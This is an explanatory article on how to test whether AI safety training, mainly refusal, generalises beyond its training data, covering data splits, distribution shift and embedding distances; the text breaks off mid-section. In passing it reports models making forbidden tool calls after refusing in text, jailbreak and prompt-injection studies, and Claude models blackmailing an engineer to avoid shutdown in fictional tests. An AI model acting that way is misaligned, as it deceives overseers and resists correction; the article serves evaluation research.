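# Held-out tests of whether AI safety behaviours generalise beyond their training data

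## Why a random test set overstates how well safety training generalises

Developers train large language models on examples of safety behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests or not deceiving users. These examples can't cover everything a user might type, so held-out tests check whether a behaviour also appears on prompts unlike the ones in training. The results depend heavily on how the tester picks those prompts. The most common method is to pick them at random from the same collection as the training prompts, which tends to overstate how well the behaviour generalises.

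### Training and testing a refusal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large general collection, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it by training it on a much smaller set of examples that show the responses they want, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to make such responses more probable. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) uses a harmful-request dataset in which each row holds a harmful prompt, a refusal and a compliant response. Developers can use such rows to train a model towards refusal and away from compliance.

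A model that refused every request would score perfectly on harmful prompts but be useless, so testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) scores models on 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless prompts close to them in meaning, and another 1,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as provocatively phrased chemistry questions. Harmless prompts also help test generalisation. If fine-tuning has taught a model to refuse any prompt containing the word "explosive", its refusals will seem to generalise well unless the test includes harmless uses of the word, such as a question about explosive population growth.

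Machine learning developers normally divide their examples into three sets to avoid grading a model on material it has memorised. They fit the model on the training set, and they use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as how long to train. They don't use the test set until they have made those choices, because each choice based on a score tailors the model slightly to the examples used to calculate it. Strictly, a held-out set is one that played no part in training or in any decision during development. Researchers use the term more loosely in practice. For example, *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* describes 128 rows as held out although they are used to monitor the model during its construction, which is the purpose of a validation set.

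Researchers usually split examples into training and test sets at random. A random split works well if the examples are independent of one another and the model's later inputs come from the same process that produced the examples. Collections of safety prompts often violate both conditions.

### Siblings in the test set

In an invented example, a developer writes 1,000 harmful prompts from 100 templates, ten per template. One template might be "write a message that persuades my [relative] to reveal their [account] password", and its ten prompts differ only in the relative and the account. The developer then randomly assigns 900 prompts to training and 100 to the test set. Each test prompt shares its template with nine others, of which about eight, on average, land in the training set. The chance that none of them do is below one in a billion.

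Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses nearly every test prompt. It may have learned that the kinds of request in the templates are harmful, such as tricking people out of their passwords. Or it may have learned to recognise the 100 sentence frames, so that it refuses any request that fits one of them but only 40% of other harmful requests. The random split gives both models almost the same score.

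To tell them apart, the developer can hold out ten whole templates, train on the 900 prompts from the other 90, and test on the 100 prompts from the held-out ten. Both sets are the same size as before, but no test prompt shares a template with a training prompt. The frame-recogniser's score falls to about 40%, while a model that learned something broader keeps most of its score.

Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The random split estimates how often the model refuses new fillings of templates it trained on. Holding out templates estimates how often it refuses requests in a new template, though still one by the same writer, in the same language and probably about similar harms. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a way to restore refusal in fine-tuned models without further training, uses about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to fit its method and the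 other 40% to score it. It correctly describes the result as generalisation within the benchmark suite, not transfer to a different distribution of prompts.

The problem predates safety training. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) examined systems that translate English questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The usual split put each question in either the training set or the test set, but the same query could appear in both, with different names and phrasing. High scores therefore mostly reflected how well systems handled rewordings of queries they had already seen. The researchers built a system that only picks a query template from the training data and fills in the blanks. It cannot produce a new query, yet under the usual split it was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets. To fix this, they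 assigned each query, with all its questions, to a single set.

Linjordet and Balog (2020), in *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, measured the effect on a similar task, using a dataset of almost 900,000 question–query pairs generated from templates. They scored outputs by BLEU, which rates overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100. Their two stronger model designs scored about 79 and 81 under random splits, but both fell to about 54 when they held out whole templates. The somewhat smaller training set in the second case cannot explain the fall, since the same models scored about 85 on fresh examples from templates they had trained on. The models did not rely entirely on memorisation, since both designs also improved on the unseen templates with more training data.

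It is unclear how far such numbers apply to refusal, because Linjordet and Balog trained small networks from scratch. A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal of general knowledge before fine-tuning. Pretrained models can also generalise poorly, however. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) cites an analysis of one dataset in which BART, a pretrained model, correctly answered 76% of the test questions it had seen in training, but under 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. Refusal might generalise more easily, since it requires a rule rather than the particular facts needed for that task, but only testing refusal itself would show whether it does.

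Safety datasets can contain many rows built from the same question. To train classifiers that recognise harmful responses from language models, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, put 9,968 source prompts to 16 models under several attack techniques. They collected 563,216 prompt–response pairs, an average of more than 50 per prompt. A random split of those rows would have put the same questions in both the training and test sets, and a classifier could have scored well by remembering which questions tend to draw harmful answers. The researchers therefore kept all rows with the same question on the same side of the split. For the final test, they took prompts from two benchmarks that had contributed nothing to training. For classifiers of malicious prompts, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that a rotating random split gave scores 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than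 holding out whole datasets did.

Even a split by template can leak if the templates are related. GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark, has templates at three levels of difficulty, all derived from the same 100 questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) uses a small pilot sample of the benchmark to plan larger evaluations, and its first analysis divided the templates into pilot and held-out sets separately at each level. In each of 20 such splits, at least 28 of the roughly 35 original questions in the pilot set also appeared in the held-out set at another level. Redoing the split by original question made one of the proposed statistical corrections look less effective. A refusal dataset has the same structure if its author wrote one request and then produced a polite version, a role-play version and a Spanish version. The original request and all its variants have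 to go in the same set.

Holding out whole groups leaves fewer independent groups in the test set. In the invented example, a random test set covers about 65 of the 100 templates and the stricter one covers ten, so a model that fails on a single template there loses ten points. Coverage can also become uneven. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reading the structure of forms, draws its 1,100 test documents from only 11 templates. None of them are government or immigration forms, which make up over a quarter of the training templates. A tester can recover some breadth by repeating the exercise with different groups held out each time, but this requires training the model again for every repetition.

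### Finding siblings without labels

The developer in the example knows which template produced each prompt, but real collections often lack such a record. Linjordet and Balog had to reconstruct theirs by matching question wording and query contents, and they acknowledge some uncertainty in the result. When prompts were not generated from templates, or come from many authors, the tester needs another way to decide which ones are alike.

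The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a model uses to represent a text. A good embedding model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list gives the coordinates of a point. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin, so it is zero for two points in the same direction, however far out each one is, and grows as the angle widens.

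A clustering algorithm can use these distances to sort the points into groups. In k-means, a popular choice, the tester chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k provisional centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The tester can then keep each cluster whole when dividing the data.

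Clusters are an imperfect substitute for knowing how the prompts were produced. The clusters k-means finds depend on k and on the initial centres, and they need not match the templates. In the password example, k-means might well put every prompt about bank accounts in one cluster and every prompt about email in another. Prompts from a single template would then be spread over several clusters and could end up in both the training and test sets.

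### Changed inputs and changed rules

Removing siblings makes test prompts less familiar, but "unfamiliar" can mean several things, as can the common label "out of distribution". The label is informative only if the tester says how the test prompts differ from the training data in their source or in the process that produced them.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule for the correct response stays the same. For example, a model is trained to refuse plain English requests for help making a pipe bomb, then tested on the same request in Swahili, or as a screenplay scene that needs working instructions. The model should still refuse, and if it complies, the behaviour has failed to generalise.

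Under concept shift, the rule for the correct response changes, so the same prompt calls for a different answer. Suppose safety training teaches a model to refuse when someone asks which household chemicals produce toxic gas when mixed. The model is then adopted by a poison-control helpline, whose policy is to answer that question because callers need to know. If the model still refuses, it is doing what it was trained to do, and counting the refusal as a failure of generalisation would confuse a disagreement between two policies with a defect in the model. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because if the helpline's instructions accompany every prompt, a tester could treat them as part of a changed input and write one rule that covers both settings.

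Concept shift can occur unnoticed when training and test data come from different benchmarks, because benchmarks define harm differently. Jeon and colleagues had seven automated judges label the same responses as harmful or safe. Agreement was about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The disagreements were systematic, with judges that checked for compliance diverging from those that applied a fixed list of harm categories. A low score on an outside benchmark may therefore partly reflect a different definition of harm. Testers can check for this by relabelling a sample of the test prompts under the policy used in training.

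Covariate shift is also a problem for behaviours other than refusal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate automated audits. The standard of good conduct was the same in both, and only the situations differed. A developer who saw only the test result would have thought the problem largely solved.

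### Unfamiliar prompts and adversarial search

Everything so far concerns a fixed set of prompts, chosen without regard to how the model responds. The average score on such a set estimates how often the model behaves correctly on prompts of that kind. But attackers need to succeed only once, and they revise their prompts after seeing the model's responses.

Suppose a model complies with 1% of unfamiliar harmful prompts of a certain kind. A fixed test of 100 such prompts has a 37% chance of finding no failures. But someone who submits 500 new prompts of the same kind has a better than 99% chance of at least one success, and a person who learns from each refusal will probably need far fewer.

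Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Evaluation Game* that because the space of possible inputs is unbounded, fine-tuning on a finite list of jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) cannot formally guarantee coverage of the rest. They model testing as a contest in which an evaluator keeps transforming old queries into new ones, while a trainer fine-tunes the model on the queries seen so far. A fixed benchmark includes neither the evaluator's new queries nor the trainer's updates, so a model can score well on unfamiliar prompts and still be easily defeated by a determined attacker. One successful jailbreak after thousands of attempts is also little evidence of how the model treats ordinary harmful requests outside its training data.

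## Stating what the test should show

Before dividing any data, the tester has to decide what claim the result should support. "The model's refusals generalise" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what counts as a correct response, which training the behaviour should generalise from, or how the new inputs differ from the old ones. Different choices require different test prompts and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

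### The behaviour and the correct response

Refusal is harder to define once a model can do more than write. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave a tool for fetching web pages to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers asked for harmful help and supplied the address of a relevant page. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of the requests, so a tester who defined the correct response as "does not fetch the page" would rank it the safest of the seven. But it usually answered from memory instead, and in total it gave harmful responses to 67.2% of the requests, the third-worst result. Other models refused in writing but called the tool anyway. Across all seven, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

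The correct response can also lie between refusal and full compliance. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a multilingual safety dataset that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones from the same template. They separated harmless requests that deserve a full answer from those that call for a useful answer without dangerous details, and excluded the second group when measuring over-refusal. Safety experts who spoke the languages endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels they reviewed but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some apparent over-refusals may be defensible.

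The tester should write down the correct response to each kind of test prompt, including borderline cases, before seeing the model's responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats the scoring rule as part of the test distribution, so using a different judge makes it a different test even if the prompts stay the same.

### Which training counts

A type of prompt can be missing from one stage of training but present in another. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an existing chat model on English refusals, then tests it in Yoruba. The fine-tuning data included no Yoruba requests, but earlier safety training, perhaps at another company, may have included Yoruba refusals, and pretraining almost certainly included some Yoruba text.

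If Yoruba refusals increase, the developer can claim that the last run had an effect beyond English. To claim that the model refuses in Yoruba without any safety training in that language, the developer would have to know what all the earlier safety data contained. The developer usually couldn't claim that pretraining contained no Yoruba either, because a model that had never seen the language couldn't understand the requests. But if pretraining included the test questions along with model answers, the test is compromised.

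The choice of stage also determines the baseline. The tester can measure the effect of the last run by comparing the model immediately before and after it, but measuring the effect of all safety training requires the pretrained model as the baseline. That comparison is harder to interpret, since a pretrained model may fail to give harmful help because it is bad at following instructions.

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned both the pretrained version of Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, and the version its developers had already trained as an assistant. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer, on a multilingual version of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The rate ended at 3.3% for the pretrained version and 3.0% for the assistant. But the assistant started at 10.3%, and an unknown part of its final score is due to its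 earlier training.

Safety also improved nearly as much in languages missing from the new training data as in the languages included. This is good evidence that the effect of the last run spread across languages. It doesn't show that the models learned to refuse in the missing languages from English-like examples alone, because pretraining had probably already taught them much about how the languages correspond.

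### What changes between training and test

Suppose the safety training data include the question "How do I get into my neighbour's house without setting off the alarm?" paired with a refusal. A tester can vary that example in at least six ways.

| What changes | A test input the model should also refuse |
|---|---|
| Wording | "The people next door are away and their place is alarmed. What's the quiet way in?" |
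| Topic | "How do I forge a doctor's signature on a prescription?" |
| Language | The original question in Yoruba |
| Format | A half-finished planning spreadsheet for the burglary, with a request to fill in the empty cells |
| Length of conversation | The original question after 40 messages about home security |
| Chat to tool use | A request to order a device for jamming the neighbour's alarm, given to a model that can make purchases |

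Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. In the HarmBench tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated variants. Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. Paraphrasing did not consistently increase unsafe answers on HarmBench, so a tester who only reworded the requests could easily have missed Olmo's weakness. On WildGuardMix, a second collection, paraphrases raised attack success in all seven models, by up to 3.7 points. The researchers' explanation is that a HarmBench request is a direct question, which a paraphrase mostly restates, while many WildGuardMix prompts surround the request with a deceptive framing that a paraphrase alters.

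The language of a request can greatly affect whether a model refuses it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages that are common online, but only 43.9% in six that are rare online, including Yoruba and Khmer. They refused about 10% of harmless requests in the rare languages, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but far less reliably. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 European languages, also found that safety training does not reliably transfer from English, although a 70-billion-parameter Llama model held up well.

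*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether refusals in chat carry over to tool use, using matched versions of each request, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools. Across five models, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led it to make a forbidden tool call in the ordinary tool version. The 10% figure is weak evidence of safety, because that model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found cases in all six models it tested where the model refused a request in text but carried it out through tool calls.

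Chat training can nevertheless affect tool use. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which included tool calls, then tested them on 296 different harmful behaviours. Harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in three models, which still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. The other four gave no clear result because one also made far fewer harmless calls, two stopped making them, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Each model was trained only once, so the experiment shows that such transfer is possible but not how often to expect it.

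Safety behaviour that holds early in a conversation may also fail later. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that for one starting prompt, the share of safe responses from GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.46 at the eleventh turn to 0.28 in much longer conversations. But the simulated user pursued a harmful goal throughout, sometimes through indirect wording, so length may not be the only cause.

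Earlier messages can also cause a concept shift. "How many of these can I take at once?" is an ordinary question about medicine unless the user has just mentioned suicide. OpenAI later reported that summaries of safety-relevant context improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of conversation length should therefore put neutral conversation before the request and check that the correct response is unchanged.

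### Choosing held-out benchmarks for ten behaviours

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) faced these choices for ten behaviours in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise ways of training small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters) to reduce failures such as deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, the agents repeatedly trained a model, saw its scores on three to five benchmarks, and revised their method. The researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents to test whether the improvement generalised.

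The hidden benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents were optimising. For example, a model may lie because a user pressures it or because its instructions tell it to. A remedy for lying under pressure might do nothing about instructed lying, and the researchers did not want to count that as a failure to generalise. The hidden benchmark also had to come from a different distribution, so that a method couldn't succeed by fitting the other benchmarks' particular material.

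They distinguished three kinds of difference:

- **Scenario:** new cases from the same benchmark. For power seeking, they held out a set of text-adventure games.
- **Domain:** a different dataset or subject. For hallucination, the agents optimised benchmarks on whether answers stick to a source, and the hidden one checked the consistency of summaries.
- **Format:** a different kind of task. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing, the hidden benchmark had the model act as an agent with tools.

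Six of the ten hidden benchmarks changed the domain, two changed the scenario, and two changed both the domain and the format. The results therefore can't separate the effect of a new format from that of a new domain.

The researchers added open-ended audits using a tool called Petri. An auditor model writes a new scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The audits target the same mechanism as the benchmarks but share no scenarios or format with them.

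The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better in the audits for almost every failure and conversation length. The audits are the cleaner test here, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit. However, beating the untrained model is a modest standard, and plenty of deception remained in the deception audits, where the winning method scored 5.7 and one of the weakest scored 8.1 (lower is safer).

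A further experiment shows why the agents needed to optimise for several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. They repeated the experiment with three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. The winning methods' average change in score on benchmarks they had not been optimised for was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

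The two criteria do not show how far behaviour spreads from the safety training data. They compare the hidden benchmark with the benchmarks the agents optimised, but the training used other material, much of it generated by the target models. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data, but an agent's own examples could still resemble the hidden test by chance. Checking for this requires comparing the test prompts directly with the training prompts.

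### The objection that "out of distribution" is undefined

One objection is that "out of distribution" has no definite meaning for text until someone specifies which differences between prompts matter. For a model trained to predict crop yields at temperatures between 10 and 30 degrees, 45 degrees is plainly outside the training range. Text has no such obvious scale, and every new prompt resembles the training prompts in some respects and differs from them in others. The burglary question in Yoruba, for example, covers a topic from the training data in a new language, so it can count as inside or outside the distribution depending on whether topic or language matters.

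*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes the problem partly to the difficulty of defining a natural distribution for language. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that training datasets are so large that it is hard to say what a model has not seen.

Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, may look like a way out. A model assigns a probability to each successive token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

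$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity measures how unfamiliar an input is to the model, but it doesn't identify what is unfamiliar or whether that should affect the response. Explaining a failure by high perplexity comes close to saying that the model did badly on an unfamiliar input because it was unfamiliar. Perplexity also reflects all of the model's training, most of which has nothing to do with safety. A fluent English request about a crime missing from the safety data can have lower perplexity than a training prompt full of typing errors.

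The best reply is to replace the general claim with a relative one. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) already noted that a designer has to specify either the unfamiliar situations a system should handle or an invariance it should respect. An invariance is a change that should make no difference to the system's behaviour, such as translating a harmful request. Testing it requires only a pair of conditions and a reason to expect the same behaviour in both, so nobody has to define the distribution of all text. The reason can come from how people will use the model. For example, if a company plans to offer it in Nigeria, the model's behaviour in Yoruba matters.

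Researchers can also vary a named dimension by degrees. To study over-refusal, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite phrases from harmful training prompts at three levels. The mildest rewrites changed only the wording, the next dropped some details, and the most extreme kept little beyond the general intent.

A weakness of the reply is that other things usually change along with the named dimension. Translating a request into Yoruba may also make it longer, more formal or less clear. Gupta and colleagues mentioned specific tools in their tool prompts but not in their chat prompts, so their comparison changes the wording as well as the availability of tools. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) show in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that adjusting only for observable differences may bias an evaluation. They derive bounds on worst-case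 performance that depend on how strong the unobserved differences are.

Sometimes the tester can use a simpler check, which is to translate the Yoruba requests back into English and test those too. If the model also refuses these less often than the original English requests, awkward or altered wording probably explains part of the failure. The objection therefore holds against the claim "this behaviour generalises out of distribution", but not against a claim about a specified change, provided the tester looks for what else changed with it.

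### When the safety data are secret

Companies rarely publish the safety data behind their leading models, and many open-weight models come without their training data, so an outsider cannot establish that a test prompt differs from what the model was trained on. If such a model refuses a request in Yoruba, it may have generalised from English, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of Yoruba refusals. If it complies, the outsider can report that the behaviour is unreliable in Yoruba, but not that English training failed to transfer, since the developer might have tried Yoruba training with poor results.

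Testers can use a public stand-in for the missing data. Developers usually do not disclose their pretraining mixtures, so Aziz and colleagues ranked languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their low-resource languages each made up less than 0.1% of the archive. This ranking supports a claim that refusal is weaker in languages that are rare online, but not a claim that the models had no safety training in those languages.

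Testing with matched prompts doesn't require access to the training data. Gupta and colleagues found that a model refused a request in chat but carried it out with a tool. An outsider with a result like this can claim that the model's behaviour is inconsistent, but cannot tell whether the developer trained only on chat.

With an open-weight model, the outsider can also run new safety training, as Nawal and colleagues did. The outsider then knows every example in the added training and can compare the model before and after to see what the training changed. The reason for the change may still be uncertain. Eighty written refusals might teach a model something new about tools, or they might strengthen a behaviour that its original developers had already trained.

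Testers can make stronger claims when a model's training data are public. The developers of Olmo and Apertus publish training data as well as weights, so a tester can count the Yoruba refusals in the data, search for the test questions, and find the training prompts closest to each one. If the safety data contain no Yoruba, the tester can claim that any refusals in Yoruba arose without Yoruba safety examples. A tester with enough computing power could also retrain the model without a particular group of examples to see whether the behaviour depends on them. Searches can miss paraphrases, which are much harder to find than exact copies in a very large pretraining collection.

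Training a model from scratch offers the most control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model on TinyStories, a collection of AI-written stories with almost no typing errors, and then adds errors to a chosen share of the words. The researchers therefore know what changed and that the model had almost never seen such errors. However, the behaviour of a toy model may be a poor guide to that of a large assistant.

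### A specimen claim

For the invented Yoruba test, the claim could settle these choices so that a 12-point rise in refusals of harmful requests would refute it, as would a 10-point rise in refusals of harmless ones.

> Fine-tuning model M on dataset D raises M's refusal rate on harmful Yoruba requests in single-message chats by at least 20 percentage points, compared with M immediately before fine-tuning. D contains 2,000 English refusals and no Yoruba. The test uses 500 harmful requests that professional translators translated from English, and D contains none of the English originals or variants of them. M's refusal rate on 500 harmless Yoruba requests, translated in the same way, rises by no more than 3 points. The claim is only about the effect of this run, whatever M's earlier training contained.

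## Measuring how far a test prompt is from the training data

Naming a change, such as translation into Yoruba, identifies the kind of unfamiliarity a test covers, but not how unfamiliar each prompt is. To test whether refusal fades as prompts become less familiar, a tester needs a number for each prompt. To calculate it, the tester has to choose how to represent prompts so that a computer can compare them, which formula to use for the distance between two prompts, and how to reduce a test prompt's distances from thousands of training prompts to a single value. Each choice can change which prompts count as far away.

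### Representing a prompt

The simplest representation is the set of words in the prompt. For two prompts with word sets A and B, the Jaccard distance is the share of their combined vocabulary that they don't have in common:

$$d_J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

"How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I pick a wine?" share five of seven distinct words, so their word-overlap distance is 0.29. "How do I pick a lock?" and "Ways to open a door without the key" share only one of 13 distinct words ("a"), so their distance is 0.92, although they ask for nearly the same thing. Word overlap is good for finding prompts from the same template but bad for recognising paraphrases or translations.

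A separate sentence-embedding model handles paraphrases better because its embeddings reflect meaning more than wording. However, it often gives similar embeddings to prompts on the same topic, even when safe behaviour requires different responses. A question about getting into one's own house after losing the key may have almost the same embedding as one about getting into a neighbour's house, although the tested model should refuse only the second. The embedding model may also give similar embeddings to prompts that the tested model represents quite differently.

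The tester can avoid that mismatch by using the tested model's own hidden states. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and revises the list at every layer, drawing on the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and in Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 numbers. Hidden states are closer than an outside embedding to whatever determines the response. But the tester needs the model's weights to get them, and they also encode much that is unrelated to refusal.

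A prompt of T tokens has T hidden states at each layer, $h_1,\ldots,h_T$, and the tester has to combine them into one vector. Wang and colleagues, whose experiments on refusal use all three of the following methods, define them this way:

- **Last token:** $h_T$. Because each token draws on those before it, this state can summarise the whole prompt, and it feeds directly into the model's choice of what to write next. In chat models the last token is often the same formatting marker for every prompt. The vector can miss details that don't affect the start of the response.
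- **Average over tokens:** $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$. Every token counts equally, so one harmful sentence in a long story has little influence.
- **Leading singular vector:** the vector $v$ of magnitude 1 that maximises $\sum_t (h_t\cdot v)^2$. This is the single direction that accounts for as much of the hidden states as possible. It captures the dominant pattern in the prompt and drops everything else, including the overall magnitude of the states.

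Both $v$ and $-v$ satisfy the definition of the singular vector, so two identical prompts could be the greatest possible distance apart if the software returned opposite signs. Wang and colleagues prevent this by choosing the sign that makes the vector point towards the average hidden state. They took the other two vectors from the last layer but averaged the hidden states over all layers before computing the singular vector. Comparing the three vectors therefore changes the layers used as well as the method of combining tokens.

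The choice of layer matters because early layers tend to stay close to the wording, while the last layers reflect what the model is about to output. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) tested how well distances at each layer of CodeBERT, a small model of program code, distinguished familiar kinds of code from unfamiliar ones. Their score was the probability that a random unfamiliar sample lies farther from the training data than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. Layer 3 scored highest, at 0.739, and the final layer, 12, scored 0.708. The input layer scored exactly 0.5, presumably because each sample was represented by a marker token, which is identical across samples until the first layer mixes in information from the other tokens. The best layer for refusal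 in a chat model may well differ. If testers try many layers and report only the one where distance predicts behaviour best, they will overstate the relationship.

### Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance

For two embeddings $x$ and $y$ with $m$ numbers each, Euclidean distance is

$$d_E(x,y)=\lVert x-y\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

and cosine distance is

$$d_C(x,y)=1-\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

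where $x\cdot y=\sum_i x_iy_i$ and $\lVert x\rVert=\sqrt{x\cdot x}$ is the magnitude of $x$. Normalising an embedding means dividing it by its magnitude, so that only its direction remains. For normalised embeddings the two distances are linked by

$$d_E(x,y)^2=2\,d_C(x,y)$$

so they always agree about which of two training prompts is nearer. Without normalisation they can disagree badly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on narrow sets of harmful examples and related the harmfulness of their later answers to each prompt's distance from the training data. In a Gemma-3 model trained on insecure code, answers became less harmful as cosine distance grew but more harmful as Euclidean distance grew. The hidden states all pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99, but varied widely in magnitude. The correlation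 between Euclidean distance and magnitude was 0.99, so the tester who used it would really have been studying magnitude.

Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much the training data vary in each direction. If $\mu$ is the average training embedding and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary and how they vary together, then

$$d_M(x,\mu)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

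Suppose training prompts have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, perhaps because they cover many topics, and 1 along another, perhaps because they are all in English. A test prompt 10 units from the average along the topic direction has a Mahalanobis distance of only 1, because training prompts commonly vary that much in topic. A prompt 10 units from the average along the language direction has a distance of 10.

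The formula needs an invertible estimate of $\Sigma$, which a small training set may not provide. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on 47 prompts, whose hidden states can vary in at most 46 of the 4,096 directions in Llama's hidden space. The estimated variance in the remaining directions is zero, so the distance there is undefined. Testers commonly add a small constant to every variance to fix this, but the constant then largely determines the distance in those directions.

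Whitening applies the same adjustment to the embeddings themselves. It subtracts $\mu$, rotates the data so that the coordinates no longer vary together, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The Euclidean distance between two whitened embeddings equals the Mahalanobis distance between the originals, but testers can also use other metrics. Ievtushenko and colleagues combined whitening with cosine distance to the nearest training sample, which raised their best score from 0.710 to 0.739. A simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignored how coordinates vary together scored only 0.547. They attribute this low score to measuring distance from an average when the data form many separate clusters.

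Subtracting the average and then normalising can also mislead. Two embeddings at (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), measured from the average, are almost identical, but after normalisation they are at right angles. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found this effect in data from a creative writing experiment. In three embedding models, stories by people who had received an idea from an AI were 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations more alike than stories by people who had not. When Liu and Shu subtracted the overall average and normalised again, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike in all three. Those stories lay closer to the average, so normalising enlarged their small differences the most. Subtracting the average without normalising again is harmless, since it leaves Euclidean distances unchanged.

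### Why many dimensions make distances less informative

Embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and in such spaces distances between random points tend to become almost equal. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the effect for points with independent coordinates. The squared distance is a sum of $m$ squared differences. If each has mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$, the average distance is about $\sqrt{ma}$, which grows with $m$, while the standard deviation of the distance stays near $s/(2\sqrt{a})$. The spread relative to the average is therefore

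$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of distance}}{\text{average distance}}\approx\frac{s}{2a\sqrt{m}}$$

If the coordinates follow a standard normal distribution, this ratio is about 41% in 3 dimensions, 4% in 300 and 1% in 4,096. The same pattern appears in a simulation in *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), where most of 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions were around 25 and none was below 20.

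A tester can check for this with the relative contrast, which compares a test prompt's farthest and nearest training prompts:

$$RC=\frac{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}{d_{\min}}$$

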